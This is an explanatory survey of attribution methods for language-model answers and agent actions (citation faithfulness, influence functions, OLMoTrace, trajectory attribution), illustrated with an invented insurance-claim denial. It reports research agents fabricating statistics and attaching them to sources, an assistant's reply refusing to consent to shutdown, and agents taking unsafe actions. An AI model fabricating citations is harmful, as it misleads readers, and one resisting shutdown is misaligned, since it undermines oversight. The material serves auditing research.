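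To find out where the errors begin, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open-source systems. In these systems, *searchers* condense web pages, *researchers* write notes from the results, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. One system also has a *reporter* that writes the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, and they sorted the errors into four main types:

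- The agent's material does not support the sentence at all.
- The material supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- The material had citations, but the agent left them out.
- The agent kept some of the citations it needed but not all of them.

For each faulty sentence in the final report, they worked backwards from the orchestrator until they found an agent that had made an error.

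| System | Claims that the cited sources support | Where errors in the final report began |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

In AI-Q, 71% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained errors, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Yet most errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator, partly because much of the researcher's output never reaches the report. The tracing method may also inflate the orchestrator's share, because it stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

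About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation problems, and the rest were claims that its material did not support. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. The orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes in AI-Q. They instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations and, separately, gave it extracts from the sources in place of the researcher's notes. Each fix raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70% on a set of 50 questions. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain.

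The test for "uncited input reliance", one of the four error types, does not measure reliance. A judge model looks for text in the agent's material that supports the sentence, then checks whether the cited parts support it on their own. For the insurance agent, this test would find that the clause and the plumber's report support the denial. It would never flag the note, because nothing in the letter needs the note's support.

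### Citations designed to be faithful

Some developers try to build citations from evidence about what the model used. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes LoDIT, which does this while the model writes. LoDIT labels each document in the context with a marker such as "AA" or "BB". At every step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token it could write next, including these markers. The markers never appear in the answer, but LoDIT reads their scores. If a document's marker scores above a threshold on more than 75% of the tokens in a sentence, LoDIT cites that document for the sentence. This adds little delay because the model has to compute these scores anyway.

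In an ordinary model the marker scores are unreliable, because some tokens and positions get higher scores regardless of content. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 examples with labelled citations, training it to give high scores to the markers of the documents named in the labels. This weakens the case that the scores show which documents the model relied on. The model learns to predict which document deserves a citation, and it could do that equally well for a sentence it wrote from memory, so a score may not reflect what caused a word even if both appear at the same moment.

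Albarede and colleagues define faithfulness with much the same three conditions as Wallat and colleagues: the document was in the context, it supports the statement, and the model causally relied on it. Their citation metric covers only the first two. Even on this metric, LoDIT did better on only one of three sets of questions (53.3 against 39.9) than the same base model fine-tuned to write citations in the ordinary way. It did worse on the other two (82.7 against 84.5, and 41.9 against 51.1).

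SelfCite comes closer to measuring reliance because it uses ablation. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a proposed citation in two ways. *Necessity* is the leave-one-out score of the cited text, taken as one piece, and *sufficiency* is how well the log-probability of the statement holds up when they keep only the cited text. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and cited text $E$, the two add up to

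$$\text{reward} = \underbrace{\log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}}$$

The $\log P(r \mid C)$ terms cancel, so the reward compares how likely the statement is given only the cited text with how likely it is given everything except the cited text. Sufficiency partly makes up for leave-one-out's weakness on repeated text, because the clause alone may be enough to produce the statement even if an FAQ page repeats the clause.

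The insurer could apply this reward to the decision "deny". The table reuses the earlier invented probabilities for removal and adds new ones for keeping only one piece. The probability with everything present is 0.90.

| Cited text | "Deny" without it | "Deny" with it alone | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.94 | −0.54 |
| Note | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.10 | −0.49 | 0.61 |

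The reward is higher for the note, which had the larger influence. But SelfCite chooses only among citations that the model proposes, up to ten for each statement, so it never scores the note if the model always proposes the clause. SelfCite also scores citations for individual statements in the answer, and for "The policy excludes gradual leaks" the clause should score higher.

Chuang and colleagues used the reward first to pick the best of the proposed citations, and then to train the model to prefer such citations from the start. Citing more text tends to raise the reward, because removing a longer passage does more damage and keeping it preserves more. They therefore capped citation length and adjusted the training examples so that longer citations had no advantage. On one set of questions, precision was 82% with the adjustment and 63% without it.

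Combining both uses of the reward raised the citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so the gain is in how well the citations support the statements. The trained model can also write citations without any ablation. Its citation for a new case is then a prediction of what the ablation would favour, and nobody has run the ablation on that case to check it.

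Abbas and colleagues tested how well the two halves of the reward, necessity and sufficiency, separate their answers from the passages from their answers from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67 across six small models. The scores therefore depend only weakly on whether a model relied on the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, by penalising a model whenever planted words change which document it cites. This would at least reward something other than support. But the model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, and otherwise cite as before.

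## Did the answer come from the documents or from training?

A citation points to a retrieved document, but the model may have learned the same thing in training. Many home-insurance policies exclude gradual leaks, and plenty of them are public, so the insurer's model was probably trained on such exclusions long before the search returned clause 4.2. The agent may not have needed the clause. The source matters most when the model has learned something that the documents do not support. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, recall that Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. If the airline had known that the statement did not come from its own policy, it could have checked the statement.

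### Asking without the document

The simplest test is to remove the document and ask again. If the answer changes, it depended on the document. If it stays the same, the model could have answered from training.

A model may recall a fact when asked one way and not another, so Brink and colleagues asked for each fact in three ways and counted it as recalled if any of them produced the right answer. By this standard, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled roughly half of the names sampled from Wikipedia passages.

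Lucky guesses are a problem when there are few possible answers, as with "approved" and "denied", so the insurer should compare probabilities rather than single answers. In the earlier invented figures, the agent still denied the claim with probability 0.60 when the clause was missing. If that fell to 0.15 when the insurer also removed the note, the remaining denials would have to rest on the plumber's report, the customer's message and whatever the model learned in training about slow leaks.

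Testing the model without the document shows what it can do from training alone, which may differ from what it did when it had the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study of six models in which adding a passage made them abandon an answer learned in training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant.

### Altering the document

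A second test is to change the fact in the document and check which version the answer matches. The insurer could rewrite clause 4.2 to cover gradual leaks and see whether the agent then pays the claim.

Jeripity Venkata ran this test on five models with 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct without a document, and then the percentage that matched the false document in three situations.

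| Model | Correct with no document | Document shown alone | Model had already answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 96 | 53 | 71 |

When given only a false document, models nearly always adopted its answer. They kept their own answers more often if they had already stated them, especially for well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 71% of the time for the most popular third of the questions, compared with 95% for the most obscure third. DeepSeek's 53% is low partly because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. The instruction had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, every model followed the false document when told to rely only on it, but the rate fell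 to between 6 and 71% when models were told to use their own knowledge. An investigator therefore has to keep the insurer's original instructions word for word, or the test won't show how the insurer's system behaves.

How consistently a passage is altered may also affect whether the model follows it. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies. In one, researchers swapped a name and left the rest of the passage unchanged, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent, and models followed them about 96% of the time. If the insurer changes clause 4.2 but leaves the heading "Exclusions" above it, the agent may not follow the new text because the heading no longer fits.

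Brink and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the test confuses the source of an answer with how a model resolves a conflict. The original clause may have agreed with what the model learned in training, in which case altering it creates a conflict that was not there before. GPT-5.5 could answer 62% of the questions from memory, yet it followed almost every false document. Its behaviour in a conflict therefore does not show which source it used when both gave the same answer.

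It helps to run both tests:

| Answer without the document | Answer with the altered document | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Follows the alteration | The model needed the document |
| Stays the same | Follows the alteration | Either source was enough, and the document wins a conflict |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Training, or other text in the context, was enough and outweighed the document |
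| Changes | Stays the same | Unclear; the alteration may have been implausible |

The case in the second row is probably common for well-known facts. The answer may then have no single source, much as when two people push a car that either could have moved alone.

Brink and colleagues used access to the model's weights to try to identify the source of its answers from its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They removed names from passages if the model already knew them, so that it had to recall them, and left in names it did not know, so that it had to read them. A small classifier trained on the hidden states distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66, so the source was only slightly predictable from the wording. However, the hidden-state classifier was trained on cases with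 only one available source. When the clause is in the context and the model also knows the rule, nobody has a correct label to check the classifier's prediction against.

### Attribution scores for facts the model knows

Ablation scores have the same difficulty, and Trinh and colleagues measured its effect. They fine-tuned copies of three open-weight models on cybersecurity texts. Without any context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2 to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the copies had learned the material. Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the model had never trained on.

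They then ranked the passages with four attribution methods, once for the base model and once for the fine-tuned copy. Three were ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which remove text. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context. To measure how far two rankings agreed, they used *rank-biased overlap*:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho) \sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

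Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, agreement on first place counts for half of the total.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Identical rankings would score 1, and two random orderings of six passages would score about a third, so several of these rankings are barely more similar than random orderings. TracLLM's rankings were among the least stable, despite its good results on sufficiency and necessity. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than the new knowledge. Testing a copy fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of the change fine-tuning alone causes.

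The scores from the three removal methods also fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. If removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, the model may already have known the passage's content. Trinh and colleagues therefore used each method's scores to label passages "learned" or "from the context", and compared the labels with the passages' true origins. All the results were close to 0.5, the rate for guessing, and the best was 0.52.

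This failure is a good reason not to treat attribution scores as labels of origin, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned copy answered correctly with no context, so the model needed none of the six passages. Removing any of them should make little difference, whether or not it came from the fine-tuning texts, so even a perfect removal score would probably not distinguish the two kinds of passage.

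### Is a near-zero score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage's score should not depend on whether the model already knows its content. In their example, a document correctly states that users of version 1 of pandas, a Python library, can call a function named df.append(). The document supports the answer but gets a low score because the model already knows this. They argue that software that discards low-scoring passages might throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

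The score is still an accurate measure of the text's effect, since the model would have given the same answer without the text. If the customer asks, "Would you have paid me if the search had missed clause 4.2?", a near-zero score for the clause shows that the answer is no. The score doesn't show whether the policy justifies the denial, so somebody has to read the clause to judge that.

A near-zero score does not prove that the model ignored the passage. An investigator can check this by altering the passage instead of deleting it. If they edit it to say that df.append() no longer exists and the answer changes, the model was using the passage. It also helps to report the probability of the answer with no documents, because when that is already high, every passage will tend to score low.

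The clause and the FAQ page posed a similar problem, but the investigator could remove both of those copies of the rule, and nobody can simply delete the copy in the weights. The equivalent experiment is to retrain the model without the texts it learned the rule from. *Training-data attribution* is an attempt to estimate the result without retraining.

### Influence functions

Training looks for weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training texts. An *influence function* estimates how some output $f$, such as the log-probability of "deny", would change if one training example $z_m$ counted slightly more:

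$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ measures how the example's loss changes as the weights move. The *Hessian* $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move, and multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a shift in the weights. This shift is small in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient $\nabla f$ then converts the shift into a change in the output. Multiplying the result by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of adding one copy of the example, and multiplying by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing one.

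The formula works well on a very small model. Suppose the model's only weight is its prediction of the cost of a repair, and we fit that weight to 100 past claims by minimising squared error. The best value is the average of the claims, say £1,000. If we add a new claim of £2,010, the influence function predicts that the weight will rise by £1,010/100 = £10.10. Recomputing the average over all 101 claims gives a rise of £10.

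The formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is a simpler approximation of the curvature and adding $\lambda I$ guarantees an inverse. The drawback is that the formula now estimates how the model would change if it had to stay close to its current state. They acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of actual retraining.

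The other obstacle is the size of the full Hessian, which would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion weights, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied. They used an approximation, EK-FAC, that treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices. They applied it only to the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

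In one study, researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The texts found for the larger model are a plausible explanation of its reply, but nobody tested this by retraining the model without that scene. Influence was generally spread across many texts, so a short list leaves most of it out.

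### Do they find the right training examples?

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind later used a method called TrackStar to search all 160 billion tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of facts, TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages included one that stated the fact. The figure was 84.5% for BM25, an ordinary keyword search that doesn't use the model.

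Yet when Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, while BM25's passages raised it by 0.83%. The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model's answer most. A model may guess that a man named Alemayehu died in Addis Ababa because it has learned which names are common in Ethiopia, and texts about other people with that name may then affect its answer more than his obituary does. But the effect of an extra training step at the end may differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of training.

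Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to that experiment by training small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, if that part was rare enough. For the facts that only the full model learned, they checked whether the sentences that influence functions ranked highest mentioned both parts. At most 26% of the top ten sentences did for a model trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35% did for one trained on a broader collection. With one leading method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact.

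Some of those sentences may really have influenced the model. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could often get the answer in other ways. But some results look like artefacts. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that gives short texts extra weight.

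Invented facts give a cleaner test because the model can't have learned them anywhere else. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. When they raised the number of documents that taught each fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share that another method, TRAK, found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This is a problem for the insurer because the rule about gradual leaks probably appears in thousands of training documents.

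Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual training loss. If the model predicts a token with probability $p$, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the alternative on the right. A trained model confidently predicts the tokens that state a well-learned fact, so those tokens add almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The fix is promising, but this result comes from fine-tuning on a small, artificial dataset. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30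 to 55% of cases.

### Matching words with OLMoTrace

Searching trillions of tokens is practical if the search looks for matching words instead of influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a search for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. It covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and works in five steps:

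1. From each position in the model's response, find the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. Discard runs that cross a sentence boundary or lie inside a longer run.
2. Keep the runs least likely to occur by chance, judged by multiplying together how common each of their tokens is.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs for display.
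5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's request and the response.

The first step is fast because the software has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds for a response of 458 tokens.

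Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same phrase without that document, having learned it from other copies or assembled it from common words. The text the model did learn from may also be worded differently and produce no match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in longer pieces of code was enough to stop the true source from ranking first. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the training data, because merging overlapping runs can join pieces of different documents.

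Matching is especially weak evidence for decisions. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgements, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's written reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision field. The denial letter might match the wording of many published policies, but the word "denied" appears in far too many documents for a match to be informative.

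Similarity searches can provide even less evidence of what caused an answer. The "Influence Tracing" feature in Eidt and Feldhus's tool looks for training documents that resemble the user's prompt. The search doesn't use the model's answer, so it would return the same documents whether the model approved or denied the claim.

### Who has the necessary data

An insurer that rents a model can run the no-document and altered-document tests, because they only require rerunning the model. Hidden-state classifiers require the weights, OLMoTrace requires the full training data, and influence functions require both. Only the provider of a closed model has its weights and training data. For most open-weight models, developers release the weights but not the training data, which rules out OLMoTrace and influence functions. OLMo's developers release both, which is why so much of this research uses it.

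An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own past decisions has that part of the training data, and it may be the part that matters most. The note about earlier claims came from the context, but the model must have learned somewhere to count such notes against customers. The insurer could fine-tune the model again without the past denials of customers with several claims, then rerun the disputed case with the note still in place. It would have to repeat this a few times because training is partly random. If the new versions usually pay the claim, the agent probably learned to count earlier claims against customers from the insurer's own files.

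## Which earlier step led an agent to its action?

The attribution methods described so far treat the context as given and score its parts. But an agent gathers much of its context itself. When the insurer's agent set the water-damage claim to "denied", its context included a report it had fetched and a clause it had found by searching. To explain the denial, an investigator has to work back through the trajectory to find the steps that led to it. Researchers call this *agent action attribution*.

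### Why a trajectory is harder to explain than an answer

The steps of a trajectory depend on one another. Suppose the note about earlier claims mattered only because it led the agent to look for an exclusion. Deleting the note from the final model call would change nothing, because the exclusion clause would still be there, so leave-one-out would give the note a score near zero.

One action also contains several choices. At step 6 of the log, the agent called the tool that sets a claim's status, with the arguments WD-48213 and "denied". The log-probability of that call is a sum, in which every term also depends on the context:

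$$\log P(\text{action}) = \log P(\text{tool}) + \log P(\text{number} \mid \text{tool}) + \log P(\text{“denied”} \mid \text{tool, number})$$

Each term can have a different source. The agent's instructions probably explain the choice of tool, the customer's message supplied the number, and the clause, the report or the note led to "denied". The agent could also have asked for photographs or passed the claim to a person. It may have acted at once because its instructions tell it to settle simple claims in one session.

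A single score for the whole call combines these choices, and one of them can dominate it. A model that has not received the claim number has about one chance in 100,000 of guessing it, so the customer's message containing the number raises the log-probability of the call by about 11.5. A note that triples the chance of "denied" raises it by only 1.1. The score would therefore rank the message well above the note as a reason for the denial, even though the message scores high because it supplies the claim number.

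### Revealing the history one step at a time

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, make use of the order of the steps. They replay the history to a model piece by piece, where a piece can be a user message, a thought, a tool call, a tool result or a retrieved memory. After each piece they compute the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The score of step $i$ is the gain it brings:

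$$g_i = \log P(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log P(a \mid C_{\le i-1})$$

Here $C_{\le i}$ is the history up to and including step $i$. For the word "denied" alone, invented figures might look like this:

| History revealed so far | Probability of "denied" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 0.11 | |
| … and the stored note | 0.55 | ln(0.55/0.11) = 1.61 |
| … and the plumber's report | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.55) = 0.09 |
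| … and clause 4.2 | 0.90 | ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 |

The gains add up to the whole rise, ln(0.90/0.11) = 2.10, and the note accounts for most of it. The report gets only 0.09 because a slow leak matters little until the agent retrieves the clause about slow leaks. The clause is then credited with their combined effect. If the agent had looked up the policy first, the report would have received that credit instead. In effect, the method uses one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over. It has an advantage over leave-one-out when an FAQ page repeats the clause, because the first copy keeps its score and only the second gets zero.

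Part of a gain may also reflect timing. A sensible agent looks up the claim right after the customer's message, before it decides anything, so a denial is unlikely at that point regardless of the merits of the case.

In a second stage, Qian and colleagues score each sentence in the highest-scoring steps. The score is the sum of the sentence's necessity and sufficiency, as in SelfCite's reward. They compute both on the history up to that step, so a later step that repeats the sentence cannot hide its effect.

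In one of their cases, which resembles the insurer's note, an agent acts as a family's financial assistant and is told to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and reports a month later that the laptop has paid off. When the user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends buying it. The user's report had the highest score of any step, and its highest-scoring sentence contained the words "high performance helped me earn $800". Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent generalized from one success to a different kind of purchase. A search for errors would have found nothing, because no tool failed and the user got an answer.

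The conclusion is believable, but the evidence for the method is limited. The researchers tested it on eight trajectories, seven of which they designed themselves, so the results cannot establish how accurate it is in general. The same model (Llama-3.1-70B) also acted in the trajectories and computed the scores. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct, which leaves the most obvious sentences as the answers. The method ranked a correct sentence first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out and for ContextCite. Those figures match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be only two items. The step-by-step stage had no numerical test.

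These logs also include the agent's visible thoughts, which count as steps and can receive high scores. If an insurer's provider hides the reasoning, the insurer's logs would be missing those steps, and the credit for a hidden thought would go to the next visible step.

### A larger test

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a Huawei benchmark of 1,351 trajectories in which agents carry out a task, do something unsafe or refuse an unsafe request. In each trajectory, one step is labelled as the main cause of the behaviour. The researchers compared the step-by-step gain with leave-one-out on 1,349 of the trajectories, counting how often each method ranked the labelled step first.

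| Behaviour to explain | Trajectories | Step-by-step gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is reliable, and the better one depends on the behaviour. The figures for ordinary tasks are also inflated by 117 cases in which little more than the system instructions and the user's request came before the action. Both methods scored 100% on those cases. On the other 292, the step-by-step gain was right 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out 12.0%. One likely reason for leave-one-out's low score is that agents restate the user's request as they work, so removing the original changes little.

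Attribution is harder when other steps separate an action from the step that led to it. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled step 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but 36.8% when other steps lay in between. For refusals, the figures were 94.6% and 44.6%. In the insurer's log, the clause appeared just before the denial and the note was there from the start, so a method with this weakness would tend to pick the clause.

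The insurer could not easily choose a method from this table, because a denial both carries out the insurer's task and refuses the customer's request. The labels are also open to dispute, because a language model helped to write and check them, and Chen and colleagues accept that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. Their format can include reasoning steps when an agent's log contains them, but they do not report separate results for logs with and without reasoning.

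### Asking about one part of an action

A simple remedy for the uneven mixture of choices in a single call is to have the investigator specify which choice needs explaining. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) takes the auditor's question as an input. In its example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. Asking "Which policy governed this action?" leads to a rule in the agent's instructions, while asking about the reservation number leads to the user's request.

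Most companies that deploy agents cannot get gradients from the model that acted, so the method gets them from small open-weight models that stand in for it. It has four steps:

1. From the question and the recorded action, a template produces an alternative action that lacks the part in question. For a question about the claim number, the alternative would be to act without committing to that number. For a question about policy, it would be to hold off and first meet whatever conditions the policy sets.
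2. The stand-in model reads the history and then a choice between the alternative and the recorded action, labelled A and B. The software computes how much the model favours the recorded action, swaps the labels and averages the two results. Call this average $J$.
3. One backward pass gives the gradient of $J$ for every token in the history.
4. The software raises the score of tokens that resemble the words of the question:

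$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \; \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e_i, \hat q)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $\hat q$ is the average embedding of the question's main words, and $\tau$ controls how much the resemblance counts. A step's score is the sum over its tokens, divided by the square root of their number so that long steps do not score higher just because they are long. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes on the same histories.

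The full system uses three stand-ins with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts it as the source. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter model chooses among the steps that at least one stand-in ranked in its top three.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated customer service and in tests of malicious instructions. The logs contain messages, tool calls and tool results, but no reasoning traces, so they resemble what the insurer has. On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, held back from the tuning of the method, the system's first choice was the labelled source 64.5% of the time. The best large model that simply read the log and answered the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The overall figures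 also average over large differences between kinds of question:

| Question | Stand-in system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is weakest at tracing values. In one case, a shop's agent gave a customer's address the ZIP code 77242. The code first appeared at step 12, when a tool returned an old order, but the system identified step 17, where the agent reused it. In nearly three quarters of its errors on such questions, the system similarly picked a later mention, because a gradient shows that a mention of the value matters but not that it was the first. An ordinary text search, like the one that traced the claim number, would have found step 12 at once. An investigator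 should use attribution for values only where the agent has rewritten them.

The wording of the question affects the result, as it should. Liu and colleagues kept the trajectory and the action fixed and changed only the question. They measured the average of one divided by the rank of the correct source, which is 1 if the source always comes first. It was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about another aspect of the same action.

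### What a correct answer means here

The 64.5% score measures how often the system picks the step that careful readers would name, since the benchmark has no access to real causes. GPT-5.6 proposed the labels, and people who read the visible history checked them. In 17.6% of cases, at least one reviewer saw another plausible source, and the reviewers settled on one by discussion.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that the benchmark rewards good reading of the log rather than measuring what influenced the agent. For 255 of the questions, the acting model was Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public, so the researchers could compute gradients from it. Two models from another family, Granite, ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen's own gradients did, even though they agreed with Qwen's actions less often. If the benchmark measured what influenced Qwen's actions, Qwen's own gradients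 should have had an advantage. The result is not proof, because gradients are an imperfect guide to influence even when they come from the acting model.

Liu and colleagues present the result as evidence that stand-ins need not behave like the acting model, which is true for the task they set. They caution that the trace they recover is "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation" and should support rather than replace human judgement in important audits.

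The limit matters a good deal for the denied claim. If an auditor asked which policy rule governed the denial, the system would probably return clause 4.2. The benchmark would mark that answer correct even if the agent had denied the claim because of the note, since the question presupposes that a policy rule was the basis. The method can quickly take an auditor to the relevant line of a long log, but the auditor still has to find out whether that line affected the decision.

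### Finding the step where a run failed

A larger body of research addresses the narrower question of which step caused an agent to fail. The standard benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents and labels the earliest step in each run whose error led to the failure. The 126 computer-generated runs average 9 steps, and the 58 hand-made ones average 29. The logs consist of the agents' actions and messages, which can include reasoning that one agent wrote for another.

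Early methods found the exact step in about a quarter of the short runs and a tenth of the long ones. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave the logs to more recent models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. That same month, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues introduced SOAP, a method whose training data needs no step labels, in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Liu and colleagues also tried their stand-in gradients.

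| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Gradients from stand-in models | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |

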